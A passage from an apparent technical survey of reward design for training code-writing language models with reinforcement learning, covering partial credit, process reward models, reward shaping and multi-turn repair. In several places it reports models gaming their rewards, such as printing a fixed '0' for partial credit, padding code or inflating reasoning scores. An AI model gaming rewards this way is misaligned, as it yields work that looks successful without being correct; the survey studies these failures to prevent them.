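|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.5 | 5.11 | 11,300 |
| Finished picture only | 92.9 | 5.08 | 5,700 |
| Progress only | 95.9 | 2.27 | 3,500 |
| Both | 97.5 | 1.17 | 2,500 |

Progress rewards alone did better than outcome rewards alone, and using both did best. Rendering less often made the results worse, which supports the claim that local feedback caused the improvement.

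This is much clearer evidence for step-level rewards than EGCA provides, but the conditions are unusually favourable. A partial drawing resembles part of the target, and shapes mostly stay in place once drawn. Neither is true of `longest_run`, whose first nine prefixes return nothing useful on any input.

### Crediting code behind successful actions

Interactive web pages are an intermediate case. A half-written page may not work, but in a finished page one can often see which code responded to a particular click. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, use this to train a model that writes browser games. An agent plays each game, and a judge model decides whether each action worked. For successful actions, the browser records the call stack, which lists the running JavaScript function and the chain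 of functions that called it.

Wang and colleagues do not trace failed actions because the recorded functions may not be responsible for the failure. If a button does nothing because the policy did not write its handler, the missing code cannot appear in any call stack. Leaving failed actions untraced avoids having to label a neighbouring line for an error of omission, but it also means that the method protects working code without locating the broken code.

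The function that was running has depth 0, its caller has depth 1, and so on. A token in a traced function gets the weight

w = 1 + β · sgn(A) · γ^d

where A is the page's advantage, d is the token's smallest depth in any recorded stack, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Tokens outside the traced functions get a weight of 1. The method multiplies A by these weights, after rescaling them so that the average token advantage is still A.

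Suppose a click calls `handleClick`, which calls `updateScore`. If the page did better than its group's average, the weights are 1.5 for `updateScore` and 1.45 for `handleClick`, so training reinforces both functions more than the untraced code. If the page did worse than average, the weights are 0.5 and 0.55, so training penalizes these working functions less than the untraced code. EGCA, by contrast, applies no update to code outside the span it selects in a failing program.

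This weighting raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's total score on a benchmark of 156 mini-games from 70.3 to 75.3. The score on WebGen-Bench, which tests ordinary websites, barely changed, from 56.8% to 56.9%, but the weighted version trained faster. It reached about 56–57% after 30 steps, while the unweighted version needed around 70 steps.

The mini-game result is hard to attribute entirely to better credit assignment. The visual quality score rose by 5.2 points, slightly more than the 5.0 for functionality, even though call stacks do not cover layout and style rules. Games often draw their graphics in JavaScript, which might explain some of the visual improvement. A control that gave the extra weight to randomly chosen functions, like the random locations in the EGCA experiments, would show how much of the improvement depends on tracing the right code.

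## Partial credit for passing some of the tests

Partial credit needs only the result of each test, which the training system already has but the binary reward discards. Locating a fault requires something besides the tests, such as a reference solution, a debugger or a browser that records function calls. The simplest form of partial credit is the pass-rate reward, which addresses sparsity but not coarse credit assignment.

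### How partial credit changes an update

Suppose a policy writes four programs for one problem, with pass rates of 0.84, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. All four get a binary reward of 0, so GRPO makes no update. With the pass-rate reward, the group has a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.33, and every program gets a non-zero advantage. The last two columns show the advantages if the group also contains a fifth program that passes every test:

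| Pass rate | Four programs, binary | Four programs, pass rate | Five programs, binary | Five programs, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | – | – | +2.00 | +1.25 |
| 0.84 | 0 | +1.31 | −0.50 | +0.83 |
| 0.60 | 0 | +0.58 | −0.50 | +0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| 0.00 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.50 | −1.40 |

Partial credit provides a signal in the group of four, where the binary reward provided none. In the group of five, the binary reward reinforces only the correct program, while the pass-rate reward also reinforces two wrong ones.

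That would do little harm if programs with higher pass rates were always closer to being correct. But consider this alternative to `longest_run`:

```
def longest_run(xs):
    return len(xs) - len(set(xs)) + 1
```

A program that counts repeated values wherever they occur and adds one returns 2 for `[1,2,1]`, where the answer is 1. It still passes four of the five tests, failing only on `[]`, so its reward is 0.8. The original `longest_run` gets 0.6, although it needs a change to only one line. In a group of just these two programs, GRPO would give the program with the wrong method an advantage of +1 and the nearly correct `longest_run` an advantage of −1.

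### Weighted tests and other variants

One response is to make hard tests count for more. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, bases its reward on the scoring of the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants earn points for subtasks. Several models write solutions to each problem, and the share of solutions that pass a test determines its difficulty level. In the strict version of the reward, a program earns a level's points only if it passes every test at that level and at all easier levels. In the soft version, a program earns an equal share of a level's points for each test it passes at that level.

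*RefineRL* (2026) counts only the tests a program passes before its first failure, then squares their share of the total. With the tests in their original order, `longest_run` would get 0.6² = 0.36. If `[5]` came first, the program would get 0. The rule therefore makes sense only if the tests are ordered roughly from easy to hard.

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) keeps partial credit small. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and a tenth of its pass rate otherwise. The tests are synthetic, and the partial reward is meant to protect against faulty ones. In the group of five above, this scale would give all four failing programs negative advantages under GRPO. It would change the advantages less in the group of four, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The program with a pass rate of 0.84 would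 still get an advantage of +0.96.

Partial credit can hurt training when it is too easy to earn. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model received a reward of 0.2 for any Lua program that finished without an error but produced wrong output. The model often printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem, and it solved fewer problems than it did without the partial reward. A pass-rate reward is harder to exploit in this way, since a fixed answer earns nothing unless it matches the expected output of some test.

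A two-stage reward uses the pass rate for initial training, then switches to the binary reward, which does not reinforce wrong programs.

### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues compared the binary and pass-rate rewards while keeping the other training settings the same. They trained three models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested them on 403 newer ones. Each run had 768 updates, and each update used 64 problems with 16 programs per problem.

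They used two algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group, but does not divide by the standard deviation. The final scores on the test problems were:

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
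| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model at first learned faster from the pass-rate reward than from the binary reward, but the binary reward caught up. The early lead was much smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial credit when correct programs are scarce. If the four pass rates in the example above were ten times smaller, GRPO would give the same advantages, while RLOO's would be ten times smaller.

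The final pass@1 scores are nearly equal except for Qwen3-4B, which did better with the binary reward. The pass@16 scores are higher with the binary reward in all four comparisons, by about two points, or eight problems. In a separate count for the DeepSeek model with GRPO, the binary-trained policy alone solved 15 test problems and the other policy alone solved 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. A real difference is more likely because all four comparisons agree, although they use the same test problems.

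The variants did not help either. Weighting the tests by difficulty gave the DeepSeek model 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. Training on pass rate for the first 256 updates and then switching to the binary reward gave 40.6% and 57.8%, almost the same as using the binary reward throughout. The weighted version only approximates *MiMo*'s reward, because Xiaomi has not published all the details. Li and colleagues also did not tune the training settings separately for each reward.

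Mistral AI had already reported a similar result with a larger model. *Magistral* (2025) trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with pass rate as the reward. Training discarded a third as much data for lack of variation in the rewards as it did with the binary reward, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gave partial credit for the share of the test suite a program could handle. The resulting policy fell on the same trade-off curve as one trained with a binary reward.

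### Why a denser signal did not help

The pass-rate reward did produce a dense signal. In groups with any variation in reward, 47.2% of programs had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1, and 77.5% of these groups contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether the updates were moving the policy toward correct programs.

They took an early checkpoint from training on pass rate and looked at problems for which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. For 392 of these problems, the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 could supply a correct solution, y\*. They then applied one small GRPO update from the failing programs and measured how it changed the probability of y\*:

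θ' = θ + η · sum over i of [ A_i · ∇ log π(y_i | x) ]

Δ = log π_θ'(y\* | x) − log π_θ(y\* | x)

Here θ is the model's weights, η is a small step size, x is the problem, and A_i is the advantage of program y_i. For a small enough step,

Δ ≈ η · sum over i of [ A_i · ( ∇ log π(y_i | x) · ∇ log π(y\* | x) ) ]

The product of the two gradients is positive if making the program y_i more likely also makes the correct solution y\* more likely. Penalizing such a program therefore makes the correct solution less likely.

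Across the 392 problems, Δ was mostly near zero. The researchers looked more closely at 20 of them and found that many groups contained some programs whose updates made y\* more likely and others whose updates made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled. When they added a rewritten version of y\* to the group, the probability of y\* rose noticeably. This is expected, since learning a rewritten solution should make the original more likely, and it confirms that the probe can detect progress.

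The probe explains why partial credit helps so little on unsolved problems, but not why the pass-rate reward would do worse than the binary one, which makes no update on those problems. A more plausible cause is that the pass-rate reward reinforces wrong programs alongside correct ones, as in the group of five. The probe also follows only one correct solution per problem, written by another model, and the policy might have been moving toward a different one.

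One of their examples shows how the pass rate can mislead. The task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the numbers into a huge integer and divides it by each entry. It passes 84% of the tests but times out on the larger ones. Another program takes a more promising approach but has a logical error and a lower pass rate. If the two programs had the pass rates of 0.84 and 0.2 from the earlier group, training would reinforce the brute-force program with an advantage of +1.31 and penalize the promising one with −0.64.

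To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failing program with the correct solution. They classed a program as helpful if it was close to that solution and needed only a small repair, and as harmful if it used a different algorithm, relied on a heuristic or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 problems, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

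In the other 202 problems with both kinds of program, the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one, so pass rate is a noisy but useful guide. The frequency of conflicting updates depends heavily on the judge. It was 57.4% in the main analysis, but ranged from 21.5% to 41.9% with other prompts or with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The share of problems where a harmful program scored highest was more stable, at 28.8% to 37.4%. Comparing against a single solution may also exaggerate the problem, because a program that uses a different algorithm can be close to another correct solution.

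### Where partial credit has helped

Other experiments have found a benefit. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports 61.0% on LiveCodeBench with the pass-rate reward and 59.2% with the binary one. It also cites higher average rewards during training, but these are not evidence of better learning, because a program's pass rate is never lower than its binary reward. PRIME (2025), which learns a process reward model from outcome labels, uses pass rate as the outcome reward for code. As Li and colleagues point out, its experiments do not isolate the effect of that choice.

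The most dramatic success came from a two-stage reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called DELTA, which includes puzzles based on the game Manufactoria. In one family, a program written in an unfamiliar language must accept coloured tapes that contain a given sequence. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

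Training with the binary reward alone made no progress. Training with the pass-rate reward made progress at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. When Sun and colleagues used pass rate as a warm-up and then switched to the binary reward, the policy solved fewer than 1% of puzzles for about 450 more steps. It then improved abruptly and reached nearly 100%.

The two-stage reward probably helped here, but not in the comparison by Li and colleagues, because the models started with very different success rates. Their DeepSeek model solved about three quarters of its training problems at least once, so the binary reward already had plenty of successes to reinforce, whereas the Manufactoria policy started with none. Each Manufactoria training step sampled 768 programs, so raising the success rate from zero to even 0.5% would provide about four successes per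 step. The puzzles also share a strategy, so a rare success on one can help with the rest more than it would in a mixed collection of programming problems.

Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to training without a value function. They tested it only on Python contest problems, with models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. A value function would change the baseline but not which of two programs for the same problem has the higher reward, so it seems unlikely to fix the ranking errors by itself.

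Better weights might. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, a different team from the one that trained models to write browser games, argue that easy tests dominate the pass rate because there are so many of them. Before training, on 53% of problems in a dataset called TACO, Qwen3-8B found more than nine tenths of the tests easy, meaning that over 80% of its programs passed them. Their method, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

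w_j = exp(−α · ρ_j) / N(ρ_j)

where ρ_j is the share of sampled programs that pass the test, N(ρ_j) is a smoothed count of tests with similar pass rates, and α controls how much harder tests count. Twenty tests that nearly every program passes then have about as much combined weight as one such test would have alone. VeRPO also adds a binary reward for solving the whole problem. With up to four attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B had these scores on problems from the contest site Codeforces:

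| Training reward | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Binary, with standard GRPO | 31.6% |
| Pass rate only | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's binary part only | 34.7% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests only | 37.6% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4% |

Full VeRPO scored 8.8 points higher than standard GRPO, but about three of those points came without partial credit. They may be explained by VeRPO's binary part, which favours solutions that take fewer attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation. Adding the weighted tests accounts for the other 5.8 points, the best result for partial credit on contest problems among these studies. When the model had only one attempt, full VeRPO's advantage over standard GRPO was smaller, averaging 1.3 points across six benchmarks.

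### When each test checks a separate subtask

Pass rate measures progress best when each test checks a different part of the work. Contest tests usually run the same algorithm on different inputs, so passing 84% of them does not mean 84% of the work is done. IOI subtasks only partly solve this, because some differ mainly in input size and give credit for the same brute-force methods.

Tasks for agents are often easier to divide. *SETA* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, requires every test to check a goal stated in the instructions and removes tests that do not. Its reward is the pass rate plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing every test. Compared with a binary reward, this raised the share of tasks with useful variation in reward from 49% to 86%. This shows that the reward is denser, but the comparison by Li and colleagues shows that a denser reward need not produce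 a better policy.

Repositories do not automatically meet this condition. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to agents that fix reported bugs, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the raw pass-rate reward, performance quickly fell below its starting level. Fixed weights based on test difficulty also led to a clear decline.

The main reason was that most tests in a repository check features that already work. On average, the agent lost 3.71 times as much reward for breaking existing features as it gained for making progress. It therefore had an incentive to change as little as possible, and 58.3% of the total positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

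CodeLift tries to discover from the results which tests measure the same thing. For each bug, it samples eight patches and groups tests that pass and fail on exactly the same ones. It also treats patches with identical results as one. If d_g is the share of these distinct patch results that fail test group g, the group's weight is

w_g = d_g / (sum of d over all groups)

Tests that every patch passes therefore have no weight. In one example, an issue in the Python library pandas required deprecation warnings and a corrected module namespace, while an existing function had to keep working. The results of two of the patches were:

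| Tests | Group weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation warnings | 0.375 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Module namespace | 0.375 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Existing function | 0.250 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Tests that every patch passes | 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pass-rate reward | | 0.778 | 0.667 |
| Reward with grouped tests | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Patch A scores higher on pass rate because three tests check the warnings, while patch B scores higher under grouping because it gets two of the three behaviours right. However, the grouping depends on which patches are sampled, so tests of two unrelated features count as one group if the same patches happen to pass both.

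The model trained with the grouped reward, applied only to finished patches, solved 35.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.6% for the model trained with the binary reward. On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, where tasks are more complex, the figures were 19.9% and 16.5%. Xu and colleagues trained each model only once, so the gain on Verified could easily be noise. The larger gain on Pro is more convincing and suggests that the way tests are counted matters more than partial credit itself.

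*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses a simpler rule. A patch gets credit for the share of new requirements it meets, but only if every test of existing behaviour still passes. Suppose a task has 12 tests for new requirements and 100 for existing behaviour. An agent that changes nothing passes 100 of the 112 tests, a rate of 0.89, but gets 0 under this rule. A patch that meets all 12 requirements but breaks one existing test also gets 0, so the reward is still sparse when most patches break something.

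## Turning step scores into a training signal

Partial credit still gives every token of a program the same signal, while step scores can vary the signal from line to line. Once a process reward model (PRM) has scored each prefix, training can add the scores to the reward, initialize PPO's value function from the PRM, or use the scores to divide one final reward among the lines. The scores can also rank finished programs. These uses differ mainly in how much damage a wrong score can do, since a policy trained on a score for long enough tends to find errors in the score.

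### Extra reward at each line

Dai and colleagues add the PRM's score to the reward at every end-of-line token. On coding problems, their policy maximizes the average of

R_tests + λ · R_PRM − β · KL

R_tests is the binary test reward, and KL is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The weight λ is 0.25 for a failing program and 0.025 for a passing one. Line scores are more useful when a program fails, because the binary test reward doesn't measure how close the program came to passing. When a program passes, a large weight would add little information and would encourage the policy to alter correct code to raise its PRM score.

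Adding up the line scores would reward length. Ten lines scored 0.8 each add up to 8, while forty such lines add up to 32. With the weights above, a forty-line program that failed its tests would get 0.25 × 32 = 8, and a correct ten-line program would get only 1 + 0.025 × 8 = 1.2. The policy would therefore maximize its reward by writing long, plausible programs that fail their tests.

This is why Dai and colleagues divide each score by the number of lines, T:

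reward at line m = (1/T) · R(x, y_1…y_m)

Both programs now have a PRM reward of 0.8. If the scores stay between −1 and 1 and we ignore the KL term, a failing program gets at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so no failing program can outscore a passing one.

Training can still favour an approach that always fails but gets most lines right over one that sometimes passes. With ideal labels, `longest_run` has nine lines at +1 and one at −1, so its average is 0.8 and its reward is 0.2. Suppose another approach passes one time in ten, and the line scores of its failures average 0. Its expected reward is only about 0.1, less than that of `longest_run`.

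Padding can also still raise the average score. Thirty harmless lines inserted before the faulty last line of `longest_run` would raise its average from 0.8 to 0.95. Comments are the easiest harmless lines to write, so they get a neutral label of 0, and adding thirty of them would instead lower the average to 0.2.

This second repair can also be exploited. If a ten-line program is unrecoverable from line 2 onward, its average score is −0.8, but adding thirty comments raises it to −0.2. Unused assignments can still earn +1 as long as the program remains recoverable. The weight of 0.25 keeps these gains small, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from accurate scores.

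*PRPO* (2026) describes adding the average process reward to the outcome reward as common, but notes that one implementation uses a discounted sum. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the developers of a method called PURE object to such sums because these amplify the PRM's errors and let the policy exploit steps with spuriously high scores.

### Starting the value function from the PRM

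Since completion labels are a rough estimate of value, Dai and colleagues also tried initializing PPO's value function from the PRM. PPO keeps training the value function on the rewards the policy receives, so errors inherited from the PRM can shrink. This use of the PRM also adds no reward for lines it overrates.

The PRM's useful knowledge can fade in the same way, and GRPO has no value function to initialize. PRM scores and test rewards also use different scales. A hopeless prefix has a PRM score near −1 but an expected test reward of 0, so the value function needs some retraining unless the scores are rescaled first.

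Neither value initialization nor line rewards was clearly better on its own. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.6% with value initialization and 28.5% with line rewards, while ByteDance's Doubao-Lite scored 28.2% and 28.9%. Both models scored highest on LiveCodeBench when the two methods were combined. On HumanEval, though, Qwen scored 74.3% with the combination, less than with either method alone. Most of these differences amount to a handful of problems, and Dai and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between training runs.

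### Rewarding changes in the score

There is a way to add step rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s' is

F(s, s') = γ · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. In code generation, a state is the problem plus the program so far. With γ = 1, the extra rewards for a whole program telescope, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel:

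[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The method sets the potential of the finished program, Φ(s_T), to 0. The total is then −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the problem and is the same for every program. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of extra reward can make a worse policy look best.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the paper, describes a well-known failure that shows why the subtraction matters. In the experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point and collected the reward on each lap. With a potential, riding away loses as much reward as riding back gains.

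Raw PRM scores resemble the cyclist's reward. Suppose a PRM estimates the chance of success, which starts at 0.6, and `best = 0` lowers it to 0.2. For `longest_run`, the two kinds of reward would be:

| Line | Score after the line | Raw score as reward | Change in score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 (`best = 0`) | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 to 9, each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 (`return best`) | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
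| Total | | 2.2 | −0.6 |

The raw score gives a positive reward to the line that did the most damage and to each of the next seven lines. The change in score penalizes lines 2 and 10 and gives nothing for padding. With the test reward included, the total reward is −0.6 for every failing program for this problem and 0.4 for every passing one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls PRMs a direct application of potential-based shaping and says they therefore preserve the optimal policy. This holds only if training uses changes in the score and sets the final potential to zero. Dai and colleagues use raw scores divided by length, with a weight that depends on the test result, so the guarantee does not cover their method. Kaduri and colleagues' progress reward for drawings is a change in score, but its total still includes the similarity of the finished picture, which is harmless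 there because similarity is the goal.

The guarantee also means that shaping can speed up learning but cannot train a preference that the tests don't reward, such as one for sounder reasoning among correct programs. Shaping has no effect if GRPO uses only each program's total reward, because shaping then adds the same constant to every total, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner whose value estimates start at the potential makes the same updates as one that receives potential-based shaping rewards. The proof covers Q-learning, an older method that learns a value for each action, and some related methods, but not PPO with neural networks. Still, it suggests that adding raw scores may differ from value initialization partly because the scores change the goal. Wiewiora also warns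 that a poor potential can slow learning badly, even though the best policy stays the same.

### Counting the score only when the program passes

Fan and colleagues protect against exploitation with a gate. In their method, ReCode, the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1 and counts only if the program passes every test:

R = R_format + R_tests + R_reasoning, if the program passes

R = R_format, if it fails

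R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. With the right layout, a failing program gets 1 and a passing one gets between 2 and 3.

Fan and colleagues compared this strict gate with two looser rules over the first 500 training steps. One always added the reasoning score, and the other multiplied it by the program's pass rate. Both did worse than the gate on LiveCodeBench, and always adding the score did worst. When the score was always added, it rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while performance on the problems stagnated. With the gate, it rose gradually as performance improved.

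The gate also produces a signal when every program in a group passes, whereas a binary reward would produce none. This signal can be stronger than the evidence justifies. If a group consists of two correct programs with reasoning scores of 0.61 and 0.60, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. It then penalizes a correct program based on scores from a reward model that was not much better than guessing at picking the better reasoning.

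Because of the gate, failed programs receive no process signal. If all the programs in a group have the right layout but fail, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. ReCode therefore does not help with problems that the policy never solves, which is where Dai and colleagues most wanted a PRM to help.

Dai and colleagues give the process score ten times as much weight on failures as on successes, while Fan and colleagues ignore it on failures. Both choices make sense given what each model scores. A line-level PRM predicts whether the code can still pass, which is no longer in doubt once the code has passed. A reasoning score measures something the tests don't, so it can still distinguish between correct answers. The experiment with the looser rules shows that a reasoning score with full weight is easy to exploit, but it did not include a line-level PRM with a weight of 0.25.

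A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 58.5% across nine benchmark scores with ReCode and 54.9% with only the test and format rewards. The ReCode version also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench.

To add some signal on failures, Fan and colleagues combined ReCode with CodeRL's graded error rewards, and trained each version for 400 steps. The model trained with the error rewards alone solved 40 of 166 LiveCodeBench problems (24.1%), the one trained with ReCode alone solved 42 (25.3%), and the one trained with both solved 45 (27.1%). The combination solved fewer of the hard problems than ReCode alone, 5 instead of 7, so these results don't suggest that it helps where successes are rarest.

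### Dividing one reward among the lines

Another safeguard is to fix the total reward and let the step scores determine only how to divide it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, do this for program repair, in which the policy writes a patch that deletes and adds lines. One reward model scores the whole patch. A second model, the allocator, scores each span, meaning a block of neighbouring changed lines. A softmax turns the span scores into shares:

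w_l = exp(s_l / τ) / (sum over all spans j of exp(s_j / τ))

Here s_l is the score of span l, and τ, set to 0.5, controls how concentrated the shares are. With two spans scored 1 and 0, the first gets 88% of the reward and the second 12%. Each span's share is split equally among its tokens, and tokens outside the changed lines get no reward. Since the shares sum to 1, adding lines cannot increase the total reward.

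The total is less reliable because it comes from the first reward model rather than directly from the tests. That model learned to predict whether a patch applies cleanly and how many tests it passes, with a penalty for large edits. If the policy learns to write patches that this model overrates, the allocator does not correct the inflated total.

The allocator learns from rough labels. Every span of a passing patch counts as positive. For a failing patch, the method looks for changed lines in the stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the error. These direct matches supplied 62% of the labels for failing patches. A cruder rule, based on which functions appear in the trace, supplied another 27%, and the rest were uniform. Human judgments agreed with 41 of the 50 direct labels checked and 32 of the 50 function-level labels.

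The formula also handles bad patches poorly because it divides their total the same way as it does for good ones. The allocator learns to score helpful spans above harmful ones, so the span that looks most helpful always gets the largest share. When a patch's total is negative, the largest share of the penalty therefore goes to the span least likely to be at fault.

Li, Wang and colleagues justify the method by arguing that it reduces variance, the amount by which a gradient estimate changes from sample to sample. If all T tokens receive the same reward R, and their individual gradients are roughly independent, the variance is proportional to T · Var(R). Applying the reward to only k tokens makes it proportional to k · Var(R), which is smaller by a factor of T/k. In a 100-token patch with 20 edited tokens, the variance would fall by a factor of five.

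That comparison assumes that the omitted tokens do not matter, but a patch's header specifies which file to change, and that choice may be decisive. PPO limits this problem by giving earlier tokens, including the header, some credit for later rewards. This sharing should also make the real reduction in variance smaller than the argument suggests. In the experiments, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio rose by 29%.

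All the versions below start from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the figures are shares of bugs fixed:

| Division of the reward | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| No allocator | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Evenly over all tokens | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| By larger blocks of the patch | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| By spans of changed lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

Spreading the reward evenly did not help, so the benefit seems to come from where the reward goes. A control with randomly chosen spans would test this more directly. The allocator also gained 3.6 points on SWE-bench bugs for which the training data had good stack-trace evidence, compared with 1.1 points on the others.

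The gain on SWE-bench Verified was consistent across three training runs but small. In one run, the allocator led to 30 newly fixed bugs and 18 newly missed ones. Li, Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049 for this split, while an exact two-sided test gives about 0.11. The gain on Defects4J, which contains Java bugs although the model trained only on Python, is more convincing. Still, most of the improvement came from PPO with the whole-patch reward, which had already raised the SWE-bench score from 23.4% to 38.3%.

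### Step rewards without step labels

All these methods need a source of step scores, and keeping completion labels up to date takes a lot of sampling. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) keeps each new policy close to the previous one, because a PRM can lose accuracy on output unlike its training data. Relabelling during training would avoid this loss of accuracy, but Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that it takes about ten times as many samples per step as judging only finished answers.

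Their method, PRIME, uses a way to get step rewards from outcome labels alone, which Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, had developed for mathematics. It trains a language model π_θ as an outcome reward model, but defines the score of a finished answer y by comparing π_θ with a frozen reference model π_ref:

r(y) = β · log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) )

Training raises this score for correct answers and lowers it for incorrect ones. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and each line has its own reward:

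reward of line m = β · sum over tokens t in line m of log( π_θ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text) )

The line rewards add up to r(y). Yuan and colleagues show that the running total after any line is a kind of average of the final scores over all of π_ref's possible continuations. It approaches the ordinary average as β grows and the score of the best continuation as β shrinks. It therefore lies between the two kinds of completion label, the share of successes and "any success", but requires no completions.

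A fault can be located without a step label. For example, suppose the training data contains `longest_run` and a correct program that differs only in line 10. The first nine lines are identical, so they receive the same rewards. If the model scores the two programs differently, the entire difference must come from line 10.

Without such pairs, the location is much less certain, because an outcome label constrains only the total, and many ways of dividing that total among the lines fit the same label. Which division the model learns depends on how it generalizes. *rePIRL* (2026) points out that PRIME assumes the final reward decomposes perfectly into a sum of step rewards. If every program for a problem fails, the labels provide no contrast for inferring a location, though the model may still apply what it learned on other problems.

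In PRIME, each batch of programs trains both the policy and the reward model. Tests supply the outcome labels for updating the reward model, and the policy's advantage combines the step rewards with the outcome reward. Updating the reward model on each batch reduces the drift problem, but the model is learned and can still be wrong. Cui and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and report an average gain of 15.1% over a version trained only on example solutions. That figure includes the effect of reinforcement learning on outcomes, so it does not measure what the step rewards alone contribute.

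The evidence on the scores themselves is stronger, though it comes from mathematics. Yuan and colleagues' models selected better answers than a PRM trained on completion labels, and adding step labels did not improve the models further. Training the PRM took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

### Ranking finished programs

The policy has less opportunity to exploit the scorer in best-of-N selection because it never trains on the scores, but a large N can still turn up a wrong program that the scorer overrates. Best-of-N selection also has to combine each program's step scores into one number, and Yuan and colleagues use the lowest score instead of a product or an average. With ideal labels, the step scores for `longest_run` average 0.8 but have a minimum of −1, so the minimum exposes a single fatal line much more clearly.

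For completion labels, however, a perfect PRM would rank programs no better than a perfect outcome reward model. If a prefix can't be completed into a correct program, neither can any extension of it, so the lowest score is always the last one, which belongs to the whole program. Step scores can therefore improve ranking only by combining several imperfect estimates.

Ranking programs also leaves the policy unchanged unless the policy then trains on the selected ones. In the program-repair experiments, using the whole-patch reward model only to rank patches raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 23.4% to 26.1%, while training on its scores with PPO reached 38.3%. During training, running the tests is usually enough to identify the correct programs, so a learned ranking is most useful when someone asks for code and has no tests to run.

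## Rewarding each attempt in multi-turn code repair

In multi-turn code repair, a policy uses feedback from failed tests to try again. The policy writes a whole program, and a sandbox runs it on a few public tests. If any fail, the policy receives the failures as text, along with its earlier attempts, and writes a new program. The dialogue ends when a program passes the public tests or the policy runs out of attempts. Hidden tests then determine whether the last program is correct.

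*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for hiding some of the tests. A policy that saw every expected output could copy those outputs into its next program instead of solving the problem. A small set of public tests also takes less time to run.

An attempt is easier to score than a line because running the tests gives its pass rate directly, while a line's label can only be estimated from completions. But the pass rate doesn't measure how much an attempt helped later ones, which also has to be estimated.

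### Three attempts at one problem

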